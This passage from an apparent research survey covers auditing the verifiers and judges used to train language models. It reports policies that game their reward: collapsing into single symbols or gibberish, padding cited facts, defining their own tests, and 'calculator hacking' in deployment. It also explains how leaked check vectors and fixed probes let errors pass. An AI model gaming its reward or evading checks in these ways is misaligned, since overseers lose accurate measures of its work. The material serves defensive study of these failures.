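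Fine-tuning the DeepSeek model improved its results on the labelled set but made it a worse training signal. At around 450 training steps, the reward it gave began to climb well above the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, and the true reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long runs of meaningless text. Its best saved version averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original DeepSeek model and 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone. With xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the true reward throughout.

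The adversarial probes predicted these outcomes better than the labelled set did, but not reliably. The original DeepSeek model accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, yet the policy did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to discover how. Fine-tuning halved the model's acceptance of the team's meaningless texts, but meaningless text was one of the two exploits the policy found. The auditors tested a fixed list of strings, whereas a policy in training can keep trying new ones until some pass.

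Later studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found similar exploits with other judges. In one experiment, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. Another study trained against a judge with ten random seeds, and five runs collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty outputs within about 170 steps. If half of all runs collapse, a single run has an even chance of being clean, so one run without reward hacking is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

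Adversarial tests can also miss an exploit. The survey describes a model that scored individual reasoning steps and resisted an attack guided by its own gradients, but a policy still learned to exploit it. Ray's fuzzing can expose a fault before training but can't show whether a policy will find it. New probes sampled from the policy during training would catch an exploit as it spread, provided the auditor measured the false-accept rate directly rather than an overall score, which can fall just because the policy has improved.

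### Predicting the type of failure before training

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict training outcomes from an audit of the verifier alone. They used explanations of access-control decisions, which a program can score exactly from the facts they cite. They compared each verifier's scores with the true scores on six kinds of explanation for each of 60 situations.

The audit produced two main numbers. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting ties as half. It matters because training compares outputs within a group. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect on training, but ranking a worse output above a better one pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the true average, so it is positive when the verifier is optimistic and negative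 when it is pessimistic.

The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. Its true score was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training with the exact verifier. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from different random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Policy cites extra facts |
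| Checks that no necessary fact is missing | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Policy cites extra facts |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Learning nearly stops |
| Misreads each fact's citation 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Learning signal is diluted |
| Uses a language model to find the cited facts | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | No clear harm |
| Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |

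The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the verifiers that ignored irrelevant citations. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts when three determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision gave every output in a group the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps, so the policy had nothing to learn from on those steps. The verifier that was missing one rule often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and the policy trained with it did about as well as the one trained with the exact verifier.

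Selection error separated the harmful verifiers from the harmless ones, and its sign helped distinguish exploitation from dilution. The team also needed a short pilot run to measure how often all the outputs in a group received the same reward, so that they could recognise the case where learning stops. The prediction was partly retrospective for the original experiments, because the selection errors in the table came from an audit the team ran after training finished.

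Predicting the size of the damage proved harder. Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the exact verifier's final true score minus the other verifier's, and fit it as:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that update the policy

They estimated β as 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, and concluded that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error that reaches the policy. That conclusion depends on adjusting for how much of the ranking error reaches the policy. Fitting the same published results to selection error alone reverses the order, with slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The raw results also weaken the conclusion, since the two verifiers that encouraged padding and the one that misread 15% of citations all had selection errors of about 0.2, and each lowered the policy's true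 score by roughly 0.2.

The team repeated the experiments with different software, two base models and several training settings, and saw the same types of outcome. The verifier that checked whether the cited facts were sufficient did damage in all ten repeat runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The ratio between the optimistic and pessimistic slopes was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the repeat runs estimate it only imprecisely.

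The team tested several explanations for the smaller damage that failed, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and longer training. The policy's starting ability did matter for one model, where more preliminary training raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, apparently because a more capable policy could better exploit the verifier. In all the repeat runs, this verifier overstated the true score by 0.14 to 0.31, even when the damage was small.

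## Wrong labels, leaked probes and repeated use

The sample sizes given earlier apply only if every label is correct and whoever built the verifier has not seen the probes. Both conditions often fail, and collecting more probes of the same kind does not fix either problem.

In the running example, the verifier accepts 770 outputs, 10 of them wrong. Suppose an engineer labels all 770 and mislabels 1% of the correct outputs and 1% of the wrong ones. On average, the engineer marks 7.6 correct outputs and 9.9 of the 10 wrong ones as wrong. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong then appears to be 17.5 of 770, or 2.3%, when it is really 1.3%.

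### When label errors outnumber the verifier's errors

Let *w* be the true wrong share, *u* the share of correct outputs that the labeller marks as wrong, and *v* the share of wrong outputs that the labeller marks as correct. Then:

measured share = *w*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *w*)*u*

The two kinds of mistake cancel only if *wv* equals (1 − *w*)*u*. In the running example, the labeller's miss rate on wrong outputs would have to be 76 times its false-alarm rate on correct ones. With *u* at 1%, even a perfect verifier appears to have a wrong share of 1%, and it has only a 5% chance (0.99^299) of passing the zero-error test for a 1% limit. If the labels on rejected outputs are equally unreliable, a true false-accept rate of 5% would be measured as 8.5%.

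Label errors matter most when real errors are rare. Here 43% of the apparent errors (7.6 of 17.5) are the labeller's mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar proportion in image recognition, where 42% to 48% of the errors counted against the five most accurate models fell on images flagged as mislabelled. For a weaker model the effect can be small. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model's accuracy rose only from 86.9% to 88.0% when an answer counted as correct if it matched either of two labellers. Searches for adversarial probes are especially vulnerable to label errors, because they keep the cases where the verifier and the label disagree, and a wrong label can cause a disagreement as easily as a verifier error can.

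An auditor who knows *u* and *v* can solve the formula for *w*, which is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to the labeller instead of the judge. But the auditor has to estimate *u* and *v* from outputs with more trustworthy labels. If the labeller marked 5 of 500 correct outputs in that set as wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for *u* would run from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the corrected wrong share could be anywhere from zero to 1.9%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that auditing more outputs cannot remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the uncertainty about the labeller's error rate.

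### What blind and double labelling fix

An engineer who sees that the verifier accepted a function may read it less carefully. If the engineer then finds only five of the ten wrong outputs, the measured share falls to 0.6%. Blind labelling prevents this by hiding the verifier's decision, as Li and colleagues did when people reviewed 120 of their GPU kernels.

Double labelling catches individual slips. If two engineers each mislabel 1% of outputs independently, they disagree on about 15 of the 770, and both mislabel only one output in 10,000. A third person, the adjudicator, settles the disagreements, and the measured share returns to 1.3%. Relabelling only the 17 or 18 outputs that the first engineer marked as wrong takes less work and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it can't recover wrong outputs that the first engineer missed. If the first engineer misses 30% of them, the measured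 share falls to 0.9%, so a random sample of the outputs marked correct needs relabelling too.

Double labelling works much less well when the labellers make the same mistakes. If both engineers have forgotten the rule about century years, they both mark the divisible-by-four function as correct, and the adjudicator never sees it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two labellers with 1% error rates and the same correlation would both mislabel 0.56% of outputs, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent, so double labelling would remove less than half of the errors.

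Adding more judges helps slowly because their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built on weaker open models. The judges' average error rate therefore had about the same variance as that of 3.5 independent judges, from 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). Mixing strong and weak models helped more than mixing models from different companies, since errors correlated at only 0.07 between the two tiers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

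Even a unanimous vote can be misleading. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items of one dataset. Fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges' errors were independent. Those items may be unusually hard, or some of the human labels may be wrong, and the votes aren't enough to tell which.

The worst case for an audit is a mistake that the labeller shares with the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts ten wrong outputs and the labeller, for the same reason, considers six of them correct. The audit finds only four and reports a wrong share of 0.5%. More labels only narrow the interval around an estimate that is too low. The correction formulas don't help either, because they assume that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, both among correct outputs and among wrong ones. A different kind of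 evidence helps, such as running a program that the labeller and the verifier have only read.

### Rajan's audit of code training environments

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much difference running the code can make. The main audit used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task has a bug description, a human-written reference solution and a set of tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write wrong patches designed to pass the tests, then ran the tests on each patch. The model had up to three rounds per task, and the later rounds used the failure logs from the first.

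The tests accepted a wrong patch on 9 of 49 tasks (18.4%) after one round and on 14 (28.5%) after three, the figures quoted earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey. The 28.5% is the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded at least once, not a false-accept rate for patches. It also isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the 49 tasks came from only two of its 12 projects (astropy and django). Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval would be 18% to 42%. On R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, the attacker succeeded on 4 of 16 tasks with one attempt at each.

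Rajan reads the 28.5% as a minimum, since a stronger attacker would succeed more often, but that holds only if the patches were wrong. A patch counted as a success if it passed the tests, and it was labeled wrong because the attacker had been told to write a wrong patch. Some edits meant to break a program turn out to be harmless, as Abrich's did, and any harmless patches among the successes would inflate the figure.

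Rajan compared 134 published sets of results to see whether ordinary models benefit from the weak tests. Within the same difficulty level, models passed the 14 weak tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than the other 35, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points. But the interval treats the models' results as independent, even though all 134 models attempted the same 49 tasks. If pass rates varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of tasks alone would give the difference a standard error of about 9.5 points. It is plausible that models benefit from the weak tests, but the evidence is much weaker than the interval suggests.

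Rajan then tried to repair 11 tasks by having a language model write additional tests. A second language-model step, the judge, read each new test and decided whether it would reject the wrong patch. The judge rated the repair successful on 10 of the 11 tasks. When Rajan ran a sample of eight approved tests, only one worked as intended. Six failed the reference solution, and the testing software could not run the eighth. One of the six expected Django's `escape()` function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, when it does the reverse. The judge had identified what the tests were meant to check but missed the faults in the tests themselves.

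Rajan therefore added a check that runs every new test on the reference solution before the judge sees it. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Adding any of those 65, which were meant to reduce false accepts, would have made the verifier reject a known correct solution. With this check and retries, the process repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, although the judge still decided whether each test that passed the check would reject the wrong patch.

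A test that accepts the reference solution can still be invalid, because it may reject other correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. The reference solution defines that function, but a correct patch that uses another name fails. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. That rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, because the 138 were chosen for being hard, but at least 16% of the 500 were flawed. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before the benchmark's release.

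### Outputs that nobody can label

Some outputs never get a label, because the program crashes, the specification is ambiguous or the experts can't agree. Dropping these outputs means assuming that they resemble the labeled ones, which is unlikely because an output that is hard to label is probably hard for the verifier too.

The safe alternative is to report the range from counting all the unlabelled outputs as correct to counting them all as wrong, as with outputs that a labelling tool can't display. Li and colleagues did this for kernels selected by their own audit procedure. Of 62 selected kernels, 60 were clean, one was unsafe and one had no review, so the unsafe share was between 1.6% (1 of 62) and 3.2% (2 of 62). The procedure kept the share this low by selecting no kernel for 170 of the 232 tasks.

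The range is much wider for their full collection of 716 kernels, of which 172 passed the audit, 397 failed and 147 remained unresolved. The share of wrong kernels is 69.8% if the unresolved ones are dropped, 55.4% if they are all counted as correct, and 76.0% if they are all counted as wrong. The gap between the last two figures equals the unresolved share, 20.5%, so labelling more of the easy kernels would not reduce it for this collection. Investigating a random sample of the 147 with a slower method would give an estimate for the rest.

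These limits cover what the missing labels might be but not sampling error, so they are not a confidence interval. Suppose an auditor draws 300 accepted outputs at random, finds none wrong and can't resolve three. Dropping the three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0% on the error rate. Counting them as wrong gives about 2.6%, and only this second bound holds whatever the three turn out to be.

### Checks that the other side knows in advance

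Correct labels are of little use if whoever produces the outputs, or builds the verifier, knows which cases the check will cover. A clear example comes from checking matrix multiplication. Recomputing the product of two *n* × *n* matrices A and B takes on the order of *n*³ operations by the usual method. Freivalds' method draws a random vector *x* and compares A(B*x*) with C*x*, where C is the claimed product. This takes on the order of *n*² operations. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and *k* independent checks with probability at most 2^−*k*.

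The guarantee holds only if *x* is drawn after C is fixed and is unknown to whoever produced C. The comparison depends only on E*x*, where E = C − AB is the error, so someone who knows *x* can choose any error for which E*x* is zero. If *x* is (1, 1), for example, adding 5 to the first entry of a row of C and subtracting 5 from the second does not change the result of the check.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, tested this attack on computations run on graphics processors. They had published the seed that generates the check vectors so that anyone could repeat the verification. Using the seed, they corrupted a matrix product by 50% of its norm (a measure of the matrix's size), and the check accepted it. Because the check has to tolerate some rounding, an attacker without the seed could also have hidden an error, but only one of about 0.1% to 0.5%, depending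 on the numerical precision.

They also put the same corruption on four machines that should produce identical results. All four results passed the check and agreed with each other, as labels do when labellers share a mistake. They fixed this by deriving the check vector from a cryptographic hash of the claimed product, so that changing the product also changes the vector. The new check rejected the corrupted product on all four machines, and anyone can still repeat it. It assumes that nobody can predict the hash. A cheat can also try many corrupted products and submit one that passes, so *k* has to be large enough to make success unlikely over all the attempts.

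A second case involves the external tools that AI agents call. A malicious tool can copy a trusted tool's description while behaving differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, detect such imitations by sending test inputs and comparing the responses with ones recorded earlier from the trusted tool. Suppose the imitation gives the right response on a share ρ of possible inputs. If the test inputs are fixed and the imitator has seen them, it only needs to get those right, and it escapes with certainty. If the system draws *m* fresh inputs at random, the imitation escapes only when all of them fall in the part it copies, so:

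probability of detection = 1 − ρ^*m*

Detecting an imitation with 95% probability takes 29 fresh inputs if it copies 90% of inputs, and 299 if it copies 99%. The zero-error test also takes 299 because the calculation is the same.

The ProbeID team tested this on a live server with a secret bank of 256 recorded inputs. When an imitation copied half the inputs, the system identified the genuine tool in 70% of trials with two random inputs and 100% with eight. When an imitation copied 90%, the rates were 16% with two inputs and 84% with sixteen. When the imitator knew the inputs because they were a fixed set, the system never identified the genuine tool, however many inputs it used.

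The formula assumes that the imitator decides what to copy before the draw and that the possible inputs are too numerous and unpredictable to copy in full. It also assumes that the recorded responses are genuine and that the random inputs can trigger the behaviour that differs. In one of the team's experiments, two altered tools passed no matter how many inputs the system used, because no input in the bank triggered the altered behaviour.

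Probes also become less secret with repeated use. If each check draws 16 of the bank's 256 inputs at random, an attacker who records them has seen about half the bank after 11 checks. A verifier's developer who receives the misjudged probes after each audit learns the probe set in much the same way, even without bad intent.

### Repairing and choosing verifiers by their score

Even if the probes stay secret, each verifier's score reveals something about them. Suppose a deployer tests 20 verifiers on the same 100 wrong outputs and picks the one with the fewest false accepts. If all 20 have a true false-accept rate of 5% and make unrelated errors, the winner's measured rate will average 1.4%, but its rate on new outputs will still be 5%.

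Repairs have the same effect. An engineer who learns that the leap-year tests accept the divisible-by-four function can add a test for 2100. The tests then reject that function, and the probe set shows no false accepts. But a function that treats every century year as an ordinary year still passes, although it is wrong about 2000.

The bias can grow much faster when each new version depends on earlier scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) summarises the known limits for *n* test cases and *k* evaluations. If all *k* candidates are fixed in advance, the largest error in their scores is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error is on the order of √(*k*/*n*). With 1,000 probes and 100 evaluations, and ignoring constant factors, these errors are about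 0.07 and 0.32.

A simple attack shows where the larger error comes from. Someone submits many verifiers that accept or reject at random and records their scores. By chance, some agree with slightly more than half of the hidden labels. Combining the verifiers in a vote weighted by score produces a verifier that does well on the probe set but no better than chance elsewhere.

The reusable holdout limits this by adding random noise to each reported score, so that the scores reveal little about any individual label. The worst-case error falls to roughly *k*^(1/4)/√*n*, or about 0.10 in the same example. The Ladder, a related method, reports a new score only when a candidate clearly beats the previous best.

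Ordinary use usually does less harm than the worst case. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit the test set of ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 categories, and their best attack inflated accuracy by only about 3 percentage points after 5,000 evaluations. This is partly because the number of evaluations needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. Verifiers lack this protection because they have only two possible answers.

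### An audit that returns only accept or reject

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, limited feedback to a single bit. They studied language models that repeatedly rewrite both a game-playing program and its tests. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 programs played worse than a player choosing moves at random.

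Their remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), plays the new program and the current one on hidden game settings that the model can't choose or inspect. If the new program scores clearly lower, SEAL rejects it and restores the current program and its tests. It tells the model only "accept" or "reject". On the game Breakout, SEAL gave a better final result than no protection for all six models tested. Revealing the audit scores as well lowered the average result for five of the six models, in the largest case from 35.1 to 12.7, and left the other unchanged. Each average covers only three runs, and the runs behind the largest drop varied widely, so the pattern across models is better evidence than any single drop.

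The hidden audit may not account for most of SEAL's benefit. In a smaller comparison that gave every method the same number of proposed programs, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that relied on the model's own tests and restored the old program after a rejection reached 13.9.

One-bit answers slow the leak without stopping it. After ten rounds, a developer whose next version depends only on earlier answers could have submitted at most 1,023 different versions, counting every possible sequence of answers. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives a margin that holds whichever versions the developer actually submits. For 1,000 wrong outputs and 95% confidence, the margins are:

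| Accept-or-reject answers | Margin on every version's false-accept rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.3 points |
| 10 | ±7.3 points |
| 100 | ±19.1 points |

The margins are conservative when errors are rare, but they show how repeated use weakens a guarantee. They also apply only to the population the probes represent. In one SEAL run, an accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while its score under real conditions fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

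### When to retire a probe set

Auditors should stop using a probe set to estimate error rates once the verifier's developers have seen its individual probes, or once the number of decisions based on it exceeds a limit set in advance. A calculation like the one above can set that limit by finding the number of answers at which the margin becomes too wide for the claim. Auditors should also replace a set when relabelling shows that many of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels. Retired probes are still useful for checking that old faults have not come back, but passing them is only weak evidence that there are no new ones.

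Public probe sets can leak through training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of the flawed tests and partly because models had been trained on the tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies over as many as 15 turns per task, and all three reproduced reference solutions or details of the task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact pattern that one reference solution used to validate usernames when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

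## Dividing a labelling budget between random and adversarial probes

A labelling budget is worth spending only if it saves the deployer more than it costs. The deployer loses money when the verifier accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one. Suppose a label costs $5, each accepted wrong output costs $200, and replacing a rejected correct output costs $20. In the running example, with a base error rate of 20%, the verifier accepts 10 wrong outputs and rejects 40 correct ones in every 1,000, so the false acceptances cost $2,000 and the false rejections cost $800.

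The deployer could instead pay an expert to review outputs at the price of a label. Reviewing an accepted output saves $200 if the output is wrong, so it is worth the price when more than 2.5% of accepted outputs are wrong. Reviewing a rejected output saves $20 if the output is correct, so it is worth the price when more than 25% of rejected outputs are correct. The true shares, which the deployer can learn only through an audit, are 1.3% and 17.4%, so the deployer should do neither.

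### What another batch of labels is worth

A Beta distribution can describe what the deployer believes about an unknown share before an audit. Beta(1, 49) has a mean of 1/50, or 2%, and carries about as much weight as 50 earlier labels with one error. If *n* new labels include *k* errors, the estimate becomes (1 + *k*)/(50 + *n*).

At an estimate of 2%, relying on the verifier costs $4 per accepted output, less than the $5 review. The deployer considers paying $500 to label 100 random accepted outputs.

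| Wrong outputs among the 100 | Probability | New estimate | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 0.7% | Rely on the verifier |
| 1 | 22.2% | 1.3% | Rely on the verifier |
| 2 | 15.0% | 2.0% | Rely on the verifier |
| 3 or more | 29.9% | 2.7% or more | Review accepted outputs |

Averaged over these results, the expected cost per accepted output falls from $4.00 to $3.13, assuming reviewers catch every error. If the deployer expects to use 10,000 accepted outputs, the batch saves about $8,740, far more than it costs.

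Suppose the batch contains one error, so the estimate is now 1.3%. A second batch of 100 would change the decision only if it contained five or more errors, and the probability of that is 4%. The second batch is worth $492 and costs $500, so this is about the point to stop. With 77,000 accepted outputs at stake, the same batch would be worth about $3,800.

Labels have no value if they cannot change a decision. If an accepted error cost $20 instead of $200, review would be worthwhile only above a wrong share of 25%, and the first batch would have to contain at least 37 errors to justify it. But the auditor should value labels in groups, because a single label may be unable to change a decision that several could. After the first batch, one more error would raise the estimate only to 2.0%, which is too low to change the decision, so one label is worth nothing, while 100 together are worth $492.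 *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choosing between candidate systems. Its method is to stop buying labels when no affordable sequence of them could change which system ranks first, or when an upper bound on their value falls below their price.

One such bound is the expected value of perfect information, the average saving from learning the true share exactly. After the first batch it is about $1,750 for 10,000 outputs, so any plan certain to use more than 350 further labels would cost more than it saves on average. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* applies this calculation to a model that predicts death after a heart attack. Using the model was already the best decision, but the expected loss from the remaining uncertainty was equivalent to the benefit of correctly identifying 400 high-risk patients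 a year in the United States, so more validation was worthwhile.

### Search first, then measure

The calculation so far concerns one average rate. Random probes estimate that rate well but are much worse at finding rare faults. If a failure pattern occurs in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, 300 random probes have only a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of including it. An adversarial probe may find it at once but can't show how common it is.

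Random and adversarial probes work best in sequence. The auditor first searches for failures with adversarial probes, then writes a rule for recognising each kind, and finally applies the rules to fresh random outputs. For the leap-year tests, a program could flag every accepted function whose code never mentions 100. Suppose it flags 60 of 20,000 accepted functions, and an engineer labels those 60 and finds that 45 are wrong. The estimated share of accepted outputs with this fault is then 0.23%, which is a minimum because the rule may miss some. Finding 45 examples by labelling at random would take about 20,000 labels instead of 60.

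The outputs have to be fresh because the auditor notices a pattern only if it appears in the sample, so that sample tends to overstate the pattern's rate. Among samples of 300 that contain the 1-in-1,000 pattern, its average share is 0.39%, nearly four times the true rate.

OpenAI has used this sequence to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, finalized a grading prompt for each kind, and used the graders to estimate how often each kind occurred. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic.

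Across several releases, Williams and colleagues looked at the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where they could compare the simulation with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused earlier models to misbehave, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Using the selected prompts gave the correct direction 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

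Simulations with representative prompts could still give inaccurate rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real environments, including their tools. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

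### When to stop searching

An adversarial search has no natural stopping point, but the false accepts it has found give some information about those not yet found. Suppose a search has found 40 false accepts, and five are the only examples of their failure type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next false accept will be of a new type is 5/40, or 12.5%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 40 finds at random and treat it as the next one. It would be new exactly when no other find shares its type, which is true of five of the 40. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018) to estimate the chance that the next test input will reveal something new.

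The auditor can also use the estimate to calculate the cost of finding another new type of failure. If each find has a 12.5% chance of being a new type, reaching one takes about eight more finds. If each find takes six labels, that is 48 labels, or $240. The cost rises as new types become rarer, and the deployer can stop when it exceeds the damage that another unknown type would probably do. The result depends on how finely the auditor divides failures into types, so the auditor should define the types before counting.

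Good–Turing assumes that every find comes from the same distribution, which is false when the search adapts. An attacker who finds one false accept may spend the next 30 probes on variations of it. Nearly all the finds then belong to one type and few types appear only once, so the search looks finished even though the attacker has only stopped exploring. A later variation may lead to a new area of the input space and make discoveries more likely again.

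Software testers have measured this error in greybox fuzzing, which is adaptive because it keeps the test inputs that reach new code and mutates them further. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might need to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended risk level. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators made for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One underestimated the risk by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and the other two overestimated it by average factors of about 70 and 33.

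The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high without any adaptation. One test run may enter an unexplored part of a program and reach 1,000 new pieces of code. In Lee and Böhme's example, counting each piece separately gives an estimate of 10.2 after 100 runs, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the runs that contain something seen only once gives 3 in 100. An auditor should likewise count a probe once even if it exposes several flaws.

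The practical remedy is to stop adapting the probe generator before making the estimate. The auditor keeps the generator's instructions and starting examples fixed, generates a new set of probes, and applies Good–Turing only to the failures found in that set. The estimate covers only the failures this generator would still find, since a different attacker may find others.

For random outputs, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee, an upper bound on the chance that the next output shows an unseen type of failure. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. Like the confidence sequences described earlier, the method uses a running score, which rises when an output shows nothing new and falls when it reveals a new type. Because many new types appear early, the method averages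 scores that start at different times, so that early discoveries do not keep the bound high for long.

In simulations on 4,961 sessions with coding agents, the bound held throughout the first 3,000 draws in 97.3% of trials, against a target of 95%. Showing that the chance of a new failure type was below 10% took an average of 3,045 trusted labels. Using a cheap judge and checking a random subset of its decisions cut this to 896 labels but raised the number of sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943. The method permits adaptive sampling only if the tester knows the ratio between each task's probability of being drawn and its probability in real use, and that ratio has a known limit. This excludes attackers who invent outputs freely, because they can't supply such a ratio.

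### Labels that measure and labels that repair

Labels can help measure how often the verifier is wrong or correct its mistakes, and the best outputs to label usually differ between these uses. A few hundred random labels can estimate an error rate to within a few points, but random checking is an inefficient way to lower it. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline for correcting AI decisions. To guarantee an expected error rate of at most 5% however poor the decisions are, random auditing must cover 95% of them.

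Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied both purposes in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. In their system, a small model answers questions and a verifier either accepts each answer or sends the question to a stronger model. They then trained the small model on the stronger model's answers to the questions it was sent. On grade-school mathematics, the verifier's decisions implied that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds of training. A small random sample with trusted labels would have exposed the gap. The result comes from one training run, but the gap is so large that this doesn't matter much.

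Random audits were tested as a repair only in a synthetic model, because training made the real small models worse. The task was to sort inputs into ten classes, and the verifier accepted everything in a region covering 70% of inputs. Over eight rounds, training on the rejected items lowered the delivered error rate from 0.33 to a floor of 0.25. Randomly auditing 40% of items and adding the missed errors to the training data lowered the floor only to 0.22. Using four verifiers with independent blind regions, any of which could reject an answer, lowered the floor to 0.14 but required four verifier calls per item.

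Rajput and colleagues attribute the small gain to audits that fell on cases the verifier already handled well. The small model's limits probably matter too. Even when trained on true labels for every item, it was wrong 24.8% of the time. If the verifier accepted about four fifths of those errors, as it did after ordinary training, auditing everything would have left at least about 20% of items wrong but accepted. The audits would still have worked well for measurement. Auditing 40% of a 600-item round gives 240 labels, enough to estimate an error rate of 25% to within about 5.5 points.

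Choosing which outputs to check can greatly reduce the number of checks needed to repair a policy that cheats. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that had already learned to cheat a weak verifier. In their LeetCode experiment, the policy could define its own test function, which the weak verifier then ran. A strong verifier ran the problem's real tests, but only on a third of the outputs that the weak one accepted. If the tests exposed cheating, the output received a lower reward than an ordinary failure.

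As in the training experiments described earlier, an output's advantage depends on the rest of its group, here 16 outputs per problem. If *k* of the 16 pass and the rest fail, each passing output has an advantage of:

√(15 × (16 − *k*) / (16*k*))

This is 3.75 when one output passes and 0.56 when 12 do. An uncaught cheat therefore gets the strongest reinforcement when few other outputs pass, so the team audited whole groups in order of accepted outputs, fewest first. All designs in the table used the same penalty and started from a policy that cheated on 24% of outputs.

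| How the audits chose outputs | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| No audits | 53% |
| Single outputs at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups with the fewest accepted outputs first | Near zero |

The ranges cover three training runs. The last design also used about half as many labels as either random design, because its budget was a share of accepted outputs, which became fewer once cheating stopped.

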